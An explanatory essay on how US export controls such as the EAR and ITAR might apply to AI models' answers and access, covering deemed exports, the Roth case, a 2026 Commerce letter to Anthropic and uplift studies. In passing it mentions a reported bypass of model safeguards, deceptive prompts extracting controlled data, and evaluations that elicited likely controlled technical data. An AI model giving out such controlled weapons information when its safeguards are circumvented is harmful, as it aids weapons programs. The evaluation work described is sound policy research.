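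It is less clear whose speech a model's paragraph would be. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects text that people create using a language model as a tool, but does not give the model its own speech rights. They also note that courts presume it is unconstitutional to ban the publication of particular information in advance, and that the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to justify such a ban, as it tried to do against *The Progressive*. They expect courts to be more tolerant of a licensing scheme with procedural safeguards. A license for technical data looks more like such a scheme than a direct ban, but the argument applies to export licenses only by analogy, because Mark and Scher discuss the approval of AI models and the classification of AI research.

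Even a strong First Amendment right would not oblige a developer to combine public facts about a weapon, because the amendment limits what the government can forbid. The developer can decline even where the law would let it answer.

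## Who is asking, for what purpose, and what the helper knows

An American engineer who gets the same question about the same unpublished drawing from two people may be free to answer only one of them. In BIS's example of product X, technique D is controlled no matter who receives it, but the engineer needs a license only for some recipients. Just Security compares three transfers of the same information. Sending it to a Canadian citizen in Canada may require no license, sharing it with a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be prohibited altogether.

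### Nationality and deemed exports

Under the EAR, a deemed export is treated as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR, it is treated as an export to every country where the person holds permanent residency or has ever held citizenship, as Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains. Neither set of rules treats U.S. permanent residents or people granted asylum as foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs*, an older document still on its website, works through several cases involving Indian nationals. The table adds the result under the ITAR for each.

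| Person in an American laboratory | EAR: export to | ITAR: export to |
|---|---|---|
| Indian citizen with an American green card | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| Indian citizen with permanent residency in the UK | The UK | India and the UK |
| Former Indian citizen who is now British | The UK | India and the UK |
| Indian citizen on leave from an organization on the Entity List | The listed employer | India |

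The Entity List names foreign parties that need a license for items other buyers in their country could receive freely. An Indian engineer who used to work for a listed organization is treated like any other Indian national, but one who is only on leave is treated as the organization itself. A company may therefore need a license to discuss technology with the engineer on leave that it could explain freely to other Indian engineers.

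A deemed export can easily happen in a university laboratory. Suppose a company lends the laboratory unpublished drawings of product X, and a foreign doctoral student without a green card joins the project. The professor pins up the drawing that shows technique D, or explains D at a group meeting. Either act is a release under BIS's rules, which cover inspection that reveals technology as well as spoken and written exchanges. The exemptions for published information, catalog courses and research results do not cover a borrowed, unpublished drawing. If sending D to the student's country would require a license, the professor needs one before doing either.

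The student can still learn techniques A, B and C, and can walk past a closed unit of product X, since its casing reveals nothing about D. If the student later explains D to a classmate from a third country, that is another release. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* gives this kind of sharing between foreign researchers as an example.

If the professor holds the meeting by video, they need to check each participant separately. Showing the drawing to a student in Germany is an ordinary export, because the drawing leaves the United States. Showing it to a foreign student in the next room may be a deemed export, while showing it to an American in that room is neither.

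The answer can change within weeks, even for the same person and the same drawings. In 2007 Intevac, a California manufacturer, gave a Russian employee a login to a server that held drawings and blueprints for a product used in making hard disk drives. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc*, the company applied for a license that June and released the drawings to him three more times before the license arrived in September. The bureau charged those three releases as acts committed with knowledge of a violation, because Intevac had applied for the license but not yet received it. The company settled in 2014 for $115,000, without admitting or denying the charges. The settlement also covered an incident in which an employee of Intevac's Chinese subsidiary opened a file on the California server from China.

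### Catch-all controls

Section 744.3 of the EAR (eCFR, *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*) is one of the catch-all controls on unlisted items. Suppose an American firm wants to send a foreign buyer an unpublished drawing of the farm pump's seal. The firm needs a license if it knows that the buyer will use the drawing to build a rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 kilometers in certain countries. It also needs one if it knows that the drawing is for a rocket in one of those countries but cannot find out the range, so leaving the range unclear does not remove the requirement.

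Section 744.3 applies only to items under the EAR, so it does not cover published information. Section 744.6, which restricts Americans' support for weapons programs, can apply even when that support uses only published information. In its step-by-step guide, BIS tells Americans to check this rule even when their technology is publicly available. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* excludes published information from the section's controls on advanced chips, but not from its ban on supporting weapons. An engineer who uses a library book to fix a leaking pump may therefore need a license if the engineer knows the pump is part of a nerve agent plant.

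The recipient's identity can also matter more than the item. In April 2026, Coastal PVA Technology agreed to a $1.7 million settlement for selling EAR99 semiconductor equipment, which is not on the Commerce Control List, to Chinese companies on the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology*.

### What counts as knowledge

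The catch-all rules depend on what the supplier knows, and the EAR define knowledge broadly. BIS's definition covers both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or willfully avoids learning them. The standard is aimed at people who suspect the truth and avoid confirming it. NYU Compliance & Enforcement traces the same wording to the American law against bribing foreign officials, which has included it since 1988.

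BIS explains how to act under this standard in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which does not change the rules. An exporter looks for "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest a forbidden use, user or destination. If there are no red flags, the exporter can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to investigate. If there are any, the exporter has to ask about them and reconsider everything it knows in light of the answers. If concerns remain, the exporter should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS.

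BIS also warns firms not to "self-blind." A company may not tell its sales staff to keep customers from mentioning what a product is for. Such a policy would not protect the company, and officials would usually treat it as making a violation worse. An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's.

The guidance lists 29 red flags, although BIS had suspended the last one, on the ownership of foreign companies, until November 2026. In one example, a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. In others, a buyer wants a product despite not understanding its performance, or turns down the usual installation and training. One flag directly concerns requests for help, specifically to service or upgrade equipment that a third party has altered for a more advanced use that would normally need a license.

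BIS wrote most of the list for sales of goods, and some of it doesn't apply well to explanations. It is odd to buy a machine without understanding it, but people ask for explanations because they don't understand something. The bakery's order for lasers is suspicious partly because lasers are expensive. A baker who asks a chatbot how lasers work has spent nothing and is probably just curious.

### Civil and criminal liability

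The government can impose a civil penalty on an exporter who did not mean to break the law. Integra, an American supplier, sent EAR99 products to Russian customers, believing the products were technologically suitable only for civil use. When the company discovered its mistake, it stopped the shipments and reported itself, but BIS still brought a case, which ended in a settlement. Just Security argues that a developer could likewise be liable if a user obtains an answer containing controlled information through deceptive prompts, provided the developer counts as the exporter.

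Knowledge still matters under the catch-all rules, despite this strict liability, because it triggers the license requirement. A firm that had no reason to connect its seal with a rocket has not violated section 744.3. Misreading the control list, however, does not excuse a violation.

A criminal conviction requires willfulness, which depends on what a person believed about the law as well as the facts. An engineer who knows what a drawing shows and who will receive it, but honestly believes that sending it is legal, has not acted willfully. Prosecutors usually have to infer these beliefs from warnings, contracts and messages. Similar records also matter in civil cases. McBride and Dibble (2026) report that the government used Applied Materials' own emails and checklists about routing goods overseas as evidence that the company had knowingly taken a risk. Voluntarily reporting a violation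 is one of the best ways to show that it was not willful, according to McGuireWoods' *Violations of the ITAR, EAR or OFAC Regulations* (2014).

### United States v. Roth

John Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an established author on plasma technology. He and a former student, Daniel Sherman, had written a paper on using plasma devices to affect airflow. Sherman helped run Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a Knoxville company in which Roth owned a minority share. In May 2004 the company won an Air Force contract to design plasma actuators that could steer small military drones without conventional moving surfaces, and Roth became a consultant on the project.

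The Sixth Circuit's *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011) describes the warnings Roth received. Sherman told him which category of Air Force money would pay for the work, and Roth knew that category implied export controls. For the second phase, which would test the actuators, Roth signed a subcontract that acknowledged the work was controlled and barred foreign nationals from the project.

Roth nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants, Truman Bonds, an American, and Xin Dai, a Chinese national. After Sherman objected, they agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company and Dai would work at the university without it. The separation broke down, and Dai gained access to the project's weekly reports. Dai also worked with the Force Stand, a device built to test the actuators. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to the device several times.

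When Roth proposed that Nourgostar replace Dai, a university administrator sent him to the export control officer, Robin Witherspoon. Roth told her that the project was military but its subject was in the public domain. Witherspoon concluded that the data was controlled and told Roth so. Dai then left the project. Witherspoon also warned Roth not to take anything from the second phase on an upcoming lecture trip to China, and Sherman got him to agree not to.

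In May 2006 Roth flew to China with a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports, and a laptop. The laptop held a proposal for a different military project, with all but one page marked as proprietary and export-controlled. Nobody opened the files on either device during the trip, but Roth had Dai email him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's address. In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, fifteen counts of unlicensed export, and one count of wire fraud. He received a 48-month sentence in July 2009. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Export Controls and the "Deemed Export" Issue* (2011) describes the alarm the case caused among academics.

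On appeal, Roth argued that the data was not yet military because the actuators would first fly on a commercially available aircraft. The Sixth Circuit rejected this in January 2011, holding that the controls apply to every stage of a project whose final aim is a military item. An engineer therefore cannot assume that a drawing is uncontrolled just because it shows a prototype on a civil airframe.

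Roth's other main argument was that, to show willfulness, prosecutors had to prove he knew the data was on the Munitions List. The court held that they only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. It relied on a Supreme Court ruling about unlicensed gun dealing and on decisions from several other appeals courts, although one court appeared to have required knowledge of the list. The Supreme Court declined to review Roth's case.

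Under the jury instructions, he had not acted willfully if he believed in good faith that his conduct was legal, so he still had a real defense. It might have succeeded if he had acted only on his view that the research was public. But he had signed a contract to the contrary, and the university's specialist had told him he was wrong.

He also said he could not have known what was in the unopened proposal. The court accepted that he might not have seen the markings but found that a jury could infer his knowledge from conversations with Sherman and from the proposal's close connection to the controlled work.

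The court in Roth justified its standard partly by saying that only "educated parties with atypical access" to military data can export defense articles. That description fits Roth well, but it fits less well a company whose model answers millions of strangers, some of whom upload drawings that nobody at the company has seen. Prosecutors would still have to prove that someone acted willfully, and the decision does not settle whether a developer's knowledge that its model sometimes gives controlled answers would be enough.

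### What an AI provider can know

Intevac knew its employee's nationality because it had hired him, and Roth had worked with his students for months. An AI provider often knows little about a user beyond the fact that they entered the right password. Just Security points out that a model has no reliable access to a user's nationality or location, and that users can misrepresent both. But the provider does have the uploaded drawing, the request, and the account's earlier conversations.

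An export-control marking on the drawing is probably the most useful signal, because it concerns the content directly and warns anyone who reads it. It is not conclusive, because a company may print the same warning on every sheet from a template, and an old warning can stay on a drawing after the government has released it. Even when the marking is correct, the user may be an American engineer at the company that made the drawing. The absence of a marking is much weaker evidence that a drawing is not controlled, as the lightly marked centrifuge documents sold to Iraq show.

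The title block, the panel that identifies a drawing, usually gives the part's name and maker and sometimes the larger assembly it belongs to. For the leaking seal, the assembly's name could show whether the pump is for a farm or a rocket. But drafters may leave that entry blank, users may photograph only the detail they are asking about, and the same part can be used in several machines. A defense contractor's name doesn't establish that a part is military, since many contractors also make civil products.

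Under the catch-all rules, the most important evidence is what the user says about the project. A user who says the pump is for a long-range rocket and names the country has supplied the facts that section 744.3 depends on. Few people with bad intentions will say this, so a rule that relied on such remarks would mostly stop careless and honest people. The remark may also come from a novelist or a student doing an assigned exercise. A civil purpose is easy to invent, although BIS lets exporters rely on a stated one when nothing else looks wrong.

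Account history helps most when a single request is ambiguous. Months of questions about irrigation make the farm pump more likely, while repeated questions about rocket propellants and flight tests make it less likely. But the history can mislead when colleagues share an account or a consultant works for several clients, and a new account has none.

Location and language deserve the least weight. An internet address may show where a connection appears to come from, but the deemed export rules depend on citizenship and residency. A question in Persian from Los Angeles could come from an Iranian tourist or from a green card holder whom the rules do not treat as foreign. A developer that inferred nationality from language would refuse many people it could lawfully help and still miss foreign users who write in English.

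It is also unclear whether a provider "knows" what its model reads. BIS's guidance covers what employees know and does not mention software. Still, a provider that set its model to ignore title blocks, or discouraged users from explaining their projects, would come close to the self-blinding that BIS warns against.

When the signals conflict, the model can ask what the pump is for, as the guidance asks salespeople to do. A vague or inconsistent reply is useful evidence, but the model usually cannot check a plausible one. Vetting an account can establish who a user is, but not what they will do with the next answer. Asking the government takes far longer than a conversation; Intevac, for example, waited fifteen weeks for its license. Getting an answer from the government may also be getting harder, because Powers (2026) reports in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is emphasizing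 enforcement and engaging less with industry.

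## Whether an AI model's answer is an export

A provider has to consider a user's nationality and purpose only if the rules apply to its model's answers. Suppose a user in Brazil uploads the schematic of product X, BIS's imaginary 400 MHz device, to a model run by an American company. The model replies by explaining technique D, which nobody has published. An American engineer would need a license to send the same explanation to Brazil. The company has made an unlicensed export if the answer contains controlled content, that content left the United States or reached a foreign person, and the company counts as the exporter. Even if it has not exported anything, it may have provided a controlled service.

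### Whether models produce controlled content

Information can be controlled whether a person or a machine wrote it, but it is harder to show that models write controlled material. The Law Reform Institute tested whether they do, and Khawam's article for Just Security reports the results.

The institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of military items on the Munitions List, without using jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). It worked with an ITAR expert, who used to analyze for the State Department's export control office whether items fell under the ITAR, to judge whether the answers would probably qualify as technical data. Every model gave an answer that probably would qualify in at least one category.

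The institute calls this a proof of concept, not a full benchmark, and nobody built any of the items to check the answers. Errors could affect the legal conclusion as well as the danger, since a wrong dimension is hard to describe as information "required" to make a part. The institute also withheld the categories to avoid giving people a guide to evading the ITAR, so outsiders cannot check whether the answers repeated public-domain material, which is not technical data no matter how detailed it is.

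The test is good evidence that a developer can't assume its model never produces technical data, even for users who don't try to trick it. It doesn't show how often this happens, and the judgment that an answer would "likely qualify" is an expert's opinion, not an official ruling.

### Sending an answer and releasing a model

When the explanation of D reaches a user in Brazil, information has left the United States, which is an export in the ordinary sense. If the user is a Brazilian student in Boston, nothing has crossed a border, and the company has made a deemed export only if it released D to the student. This condition is easy to meet because showing the student an explanation of D reveals D. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay that disputes the government's wider claims about AI models, accepts that a user obviously receives each output.

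A chatbot's user does not receive the model and never sees its source code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that a quick look at an item may show too little to count as a release. BIS also said that a person who could get at technology but has not done so has only potential access, which is not a release either. The company may therefore have released technique D without releasing the model that explained it. If the model had declined to explain D, the company would have released nothing about D, even though the model could have explained it.

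BIS took a similar view of cloud software in 2014. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) quotes the agency's advice that "there is no export of software" when customers use a program online without downloading it. That advice covers the program but not the information a customer gets from it. A company that put an unpublished drawing of a controlled pump in an online viewer would still reveal the drawing to anyone who opened it.

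The EAR cover items in the United States and American-origin items anywhere, with some exclusions. If the company runs its model on a server in Ireland, the explanation of D travels from Ireland to Brazil, and it is unclear whether text an American model generates in Ireland counts as American-origin.

### Who the exporter is

Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items out of the United States." The ITAR does not explicitly define the term but uses it in much the same way. Just Security argues that the Brazilian user is the recipient and so cannot be the exporter. That leaves the company, which decides who can open an account, which safeguards to install and whether to screen users. Its control is imperfect, but nobody else is in a better position to prevent the transfer.

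BIS's older advice on cloud computing suggests an answer more favorable to AI companies. In 2009, it concluded that a company renting out computing power "would not be the 'exporter'" of data that a customer produced with it and then exported. If the Brazilian user ran a circuit simulator on rented American servers, the user would be responsible for the results. An AI company could argue that its model is also a tool and that the user supplied the schematic and the question.

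This comparison works best when the model only processes what the user supplied, for example by adding up the power used by the components on the schematic. It works less well when the model supplies technique D, which the user did not have. The cloud company in BIS's example rented out machines and contributed no engineering knowledge, whereas the AI company trained the model that wrote the explanation. Just Security's view therefore seems stronger for most explanations worth controlling, though the 2009 advice was specific to its facts and BIS has not said whether it extends to AI.

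Several companies are often involved. Suppose a Chicago software firm sells an application for reading engineering drawings, which sends each customer's request to an AI developer's model running on a third company's servers. The server owner can rely most easily on the 2009 advice. The Chicago firm chose the customer, but the developer trained the model and set its safeguards, perhaps without knowing that the customer exists. Just Security's conclusion covers only closed models, whose weights stay private, offered by the same company that developed them, so it does not settle which of these firms is the exporter.

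Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a user in Brazil can run one on a home computer. Nothing leaves the United States when the model answers, so any export took place earlier, when the developer released the weights. The EAR's exemption for published software might cover that release.

The exporter is much easier to identify when the user is one of the AI company's own employees. Developers test models internally before release, and these versions sometimes have fewer safeguards and more capability than the public ones. Many of the staff are foreign. If a foreign engineer in the company's California office gets an explanation of D, the company has the same deemed export problem as a laboratory that shows the engineer a drawing. The company also knows, or can find out, the engineer's nationality. Just Security recommends a technology control plan, which universities and defense firms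 already use to manage this risk. An AI developer's plan would include screening staff, training them in the rules, logging their conversations with internal models and auditing the results.

### Whether software can provide a service

If product X is a military radio, explaining it could be a defense service even if technique D is public. The rules place duties on persons, a term that includes companies but not AI models, so if anyone has provided a defense service to the Brazilian user, it is the company that runs the model.

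A company can assist someone without an employee speaking to them. The ITAR's clause on military training, for example, includes correspondence courses. But someone at the company decides what a correspondence course teaches, whereas nobody at the AI company decided to help this user repair this radio, and probably nobody there knows the conversation took place.

It may not matter that the company does not know about the help, because the definition's main clause does not depend on what the helper knows. The company also sells subscriptions so that people can get this kind of help. The definition could therefore be read to treat the company as the provider. However, officials wrote it for people who agree to help a particular customer, and the State Department does not appear to have applied it to a model.

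The EAR's rules on support for weapons programs apply to what a "U.S. person" does knowingly. The Bureau of Industry and Security has taken the same approach to AI, warning that Americans may need a license to perform "any contract, service, or employment" that they know may help train AI models for companies based in China. Since the model's developer is usually a U.S. person, though the model itself is not, the developer's liability would depend on what it knew about the user's project, and on whether it is considered to know what was said in a conversation with the model.

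An AI company therefore has to be careful about calling its model a service. Under the EAR, the company can use that description to argue that remote use is not an export, because BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside those regulations. Under the ITAR, the same description makes it easier to argue that the company is assisting its foreign users.

### The uploaded drawing

Asking a model to explain a drawing involves two transfers, one in each direction, and different people may be responsible for them.

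Suppose an American engineer uploads an unpublished drawing of a controlled pump to ask an AI model about its seal. If the provider keeps the drawing on a server in the United States and only Americans can open it, the engineer has probably not exported anything. If the provider stores it abroad or lets foreign staff read it, the engineer may have exported the drawing even before the model answers.

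In 2011, BIS advised that a cloud provider does not need deemed export licenses for foreign technicians who can see controlled data on its network, because the provider is not the exporter of customers' data. As Latham & Watkins point out, BIS's cloud opinions deal with the duties of providers, not customers. The 2011 advice therefore does not settle whether the engineer could lawfully upload the drawing.

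Under a safe harbor BIS added to the EAR in 2016, sending or storing unclassified technology is not an export if the sender protects it with end-to-end encryption of an approved standard and does not intentionally store it in a country under a U.S. arms embargo. An export occurs only when the sender gives a foreign person the means to read it, such as a password or decryption key. A company can use this rule to keep backups on foreign servers without checking every file. The rule is much less useful when a company wants an AI model to explain a drawing, because the model cannot interpret a drawing that stays encrypted.

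The Brazilian user's upload of the schematic to an American server is not an export from the United States, although Brazilian law may restrict it. Once the schematic arrives, it is an item in the United States, and the EAR may apply when a copy goes back. Under the reasoning of the 2009 advice, the user would be responsible for that return. The explanation of D is new material, and under Just Security's argument, the provider would be responsible for it. A single reply can contain both the user's schematic and new material, for instance if the model redraws the schematic neatly and adds a note on D.

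A lawful upload therefore does not make the provider's answer lawful. An American engineer may be free to send a Brazilian colleague a drawing of a farm pump, but that does not authorize whatever the model adds to it. An upload can also be unlawful when the answer is harmless. Sending a controlled drawing to a foreign server takes it out of the country, even if the engineer asks only what the surface-finish symbol means.

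### The Commerce Department's letter

In June 2026, the Commerce Department made the much broader claim that letting foreigners use a model could itself be an export. After a report of a way to bypass the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the department told Anthropic in a June 12 letter that it would need a license before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

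The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular transaction now needs a license. These letters take effect at once, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used them fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular parties in China. Georgetown University's CSET, a policy research center, had described how one might work for AI. If a foreign company planned to send an American model to a buyer who might use it to develop a missile, BIS could tell the company that it needed a license. Both cases involve a known item and a known recipient. Anthropic's models, however, were continuously available online to people worldwide, and Tech Policy Press notes that this is a poor fit for rules built around separate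 transfers from one party to another.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (the statute behind the EAR), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

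The law firm accepts that the models' reported ability to help with cyberattacks gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify denying access to a Canadian programmer. The firm also notes that the letter did not identify any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use, although the statute defines technology by reference to such items. The word "models" has been in the EAR's definition of technology since at least 1996 and did not refer to AI.

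In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) considered three things the department might be controlling.

| What the company would be exporting | Foreign people who would receive it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Employees who work with them directly | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Answers containing controlled information | Users who get those answers | Most answers contain nothing controlled |
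| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has generally not treated remote use of software as an export |

Rozenshtein thinks weights fit the rules best, since they are the actual technology. A control on weights would have kept foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, away from the models, but would not have affected the public.

He also suggests that individual answers could be technology, because the EAR's definition covers information necessary for developing or using controlled items, including software and equipment for cyberattacks. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would then have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which Anthropic disputed.

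The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that the theory about answers avoids the problem of release, but replies that the department did not rely on it. The letter required a license for the two models by name and did not mention individual outputs. Most of the outputs it would have blocked did not exist yet, so a foreign user had at most potential access to them. An engineer who knows technique D needs a license to explain it to a Brazilian, but not to talk to Brazilians in general. The government could answer that a model with faulty safeguards, unlike the engineer, cannot be trusted to withhold D. That is a reason for Congress to give BIS more power, but potential access is still not a release.

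The essay also anticipates an argument based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers let someone copy much of a model's ability, the government might argue that giving access to the model amounts to releasing it. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct human-readable source code from object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from the deemed export rule. The comparison works well for users inside the United States but less well for users overseas, because sending object code abroad is still an export.

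In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out a case for the government that starts from the purpose of the rules. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a powerful AI model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a persuasive reason to control models, but it gives less support to the claim that someone who sends a question and receives an answer has received the model.

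A bill in Congress is further evidence against the department's position. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and the bill was in a Senate committee in March. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network. Mayer Brown reasons that Congress would not need to grant this power if BIS already had it. But legislators sometimes pass laws only to remove doubt, and the bill's sponsors were mostly concerned with Chinese companies renting American chips.

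On these arguments, the department's claim about access looks weak, and its claim about particular answers would have been much stronger. A developer that rejects the first claim still has to consider the second, because the explanation of technique D is controlled information that the company gave to a foreign person, whether or not opening that person's account was an export.

### The withdrawal and the lawsuit

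On June 26, the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the remaining controls on both models on June 30. According to DW, the German broadcaster, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said that a license was "no longer required" for exports of the models, "including deemed export". The department thus ended the requirement without conceding that foreign users' access had not been an export.

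By then, one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, had sued. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company filed its complaint in a federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Anthropic is not a party to the suit.

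MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's argument that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main statute behind American sanctions, allow. The emergency powers act bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and Legion argues that this protects the model and its outputs. That argument may not decide the case, because the department did not cite that act as a basis for the letter. Legion's claim that remote access is not a release under the EAR is central to the dispute.

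The court may never decide this question. The department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to set aside. Legion could answer that the department might send another letter at any time. No ruling or dismissal appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026.

### The rule on remote access to chips

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted a different kind of remote access without treating access as an export. American rules keep the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, but those companies could often rent time on the same chips in other countries. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, a supplier needs a license to export these chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of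 computing power to companies based in China, other countries under an American arms embargo, or Macau. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined computing power. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centers, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. The rule can also apply after the chips arrive. If a data center in Germany buys chips for local customers and later wants to supply a Chinese company above the limit, it needs a license for the change of use, even though the chips stay where they are.

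The license therefore applies to the export or transfer of the hardware, and BIS does not have to argue that a Chinese customer receives a chip by using it over the internet. With the June letter, the department had no shipment to regulate because Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers, so it had to treat the foreign users' access as the export.

The chip rule also doesn't restrict what a user learns. A Chinese engineer who asks a chatbot to explain a rocket pump's seal uses far too little computing power to reach the limit, however sensitive the answer is. While tightening control over chips, BIS removed the entry for AI model weights from the Commerce Control List. The Biden administration had created the entry in January 2025, but the government never enforced it. If the department wants to restrict a model again, it could send another letter or write a new entry. Mayer Brown suggests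 a temporary listing with published technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models concern the government.

### Official guidance since the letter

Neither BIS nor the State Department appears to have published guidance on when a model's answer is an export. BIS added to its guidance on advanced computing on June 17, five days after the letter, but its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) dealt with which chips and equipment a set of controls covered.

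Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on releasing the most capable models. For now, he pointed to a June executive order that lets developers voluntarily show models to the government before release. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", as S&P Global (2026) reported. Such tools apply to a whole model, so they don't help a developer decide whether its model may explain a particular drawing.

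Just Security proposes that the agencies set stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for ordinary dual-use items, without requiring models to be error-free. For now, a developer can ask BIS to classify technique D, as any exporter can. But the developer would have to know about D, and realize that its model might explain it, before the user in Brazil asked.

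## Measuring what an explanation adds to a user's ability

Whether or not a model's answer is an export, its developer needs to know how dangerous it is, and that depends largely on its uplift. For any one task, uplift is the difference between two chances of success:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with the best other resources)

Suppose 70% of the people who ask a model about a leaking seal go on to fix it. If only 10% would have fixed it with manuals and a search engine, the uplift is 60 percentage points. If 65% would have, the uplift is 5 points, even though the model gave the same answers. Uplift can also be negative, because bad advice can leave people worse off than no advice.

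Many studies report a ratio rather than a difference in percentage points, which can make a small effect look large. Tripling someone's chance of success from 1% to 3% adds two points, while tripling it from 20% to 60% adds forty. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label for studies because the word doesn't specify how a study worked, what quantity it estimated or whether the effect was good or bad.

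### One detail or a whole project

Suppose a beginner wants to build the farm pump from its drawings. The beginner must cast the impeller, machine the shaft, finish the seal rings, assemble the pump and adjust it. If the beginner has a 60% chance of getting each step right, gets one try at each, and needs all five to succeed, the chance of a working pump is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

| Help from the model | Chance of a working pump | Uplift |
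|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6⁵ ≈ 8% | |
| One step rises to 90% | 0.9 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 12% | 4 points |
| All five steps rise to 90% | 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% | 51 points |

Each improved step multiplies the overall chance by 1.5, and five of them multiply it by about 7.6. Explaining how to finish the rings adds little to this beginner's ability, but coaching them through the whole project adds a lot. A developer that judged each answer separately could miss the combined effect of these small contributions.

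A single detail can still matter a great deal to someone else. Suppose a workshop has a 95% chance of success at each of four steps and a 10% chance at the rings. Its overall chance also starts at about 8%, but an answer that raises the weak step to 90% raises the total to about 73%. Stemmler's repair of the Iraqi test rig was this kind of help. The same explanation of the same drawing can therefore add 4 points to one person's chance of success and 65 to another's.

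The table understates the value of diagnosis because real builders can try again. If the beginner can tell which step failed and repeat it once, the chance of success at each step rises from 60% to 84%, and the chance of a working pump rises to about 42%. A model could produce much of that gain just by identifying the faulty step, without improving the beginner's skill at it.

### The user and the baseline

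The example shows why a trial has to specify whose ability it measures. Experts may already know what a model would tell them, while novices may not know what to ask or may miss errors in the answers. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) compared people at different skill levels in a trial that the research institute RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave 157 participants hacking exercises and let half the participants use AI models. On the easiest chain of exercises, the models raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

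The novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that the models mainly helped them get started. The equivalent help with an engineering drawing would be naming the part and explaining the symbols. Answering these requests, which seem the most harmless, may keep a beginner from giving up.

The baseline is usually the internet without AI, but a company releasing a model may instead want to know what it adds to the models people can already use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model, Beam, with 12 other open models on biology tests run without human users. Beam scored 52% on practical virology questions, compared with 21% for human experts, but several of the other models did about as well. Reflection rated Beam's effect on biological risk "Limited", partly because it saw no material increase in the threat compared with similar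 open-weight models. Such a comparison doesn't measure how much a model helps novices, since two models could both help them greatly and still show no difference from each other. The choice of baseline came into dispute in 2026.

Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the models' safeguards on. Half of the RAND participants who had AI got at least one refusal, so that trial measured the models and their safeguards together. A trial without safeguards better shows what a model could contribute if its safeguards failed.

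### Paper plans and physical results

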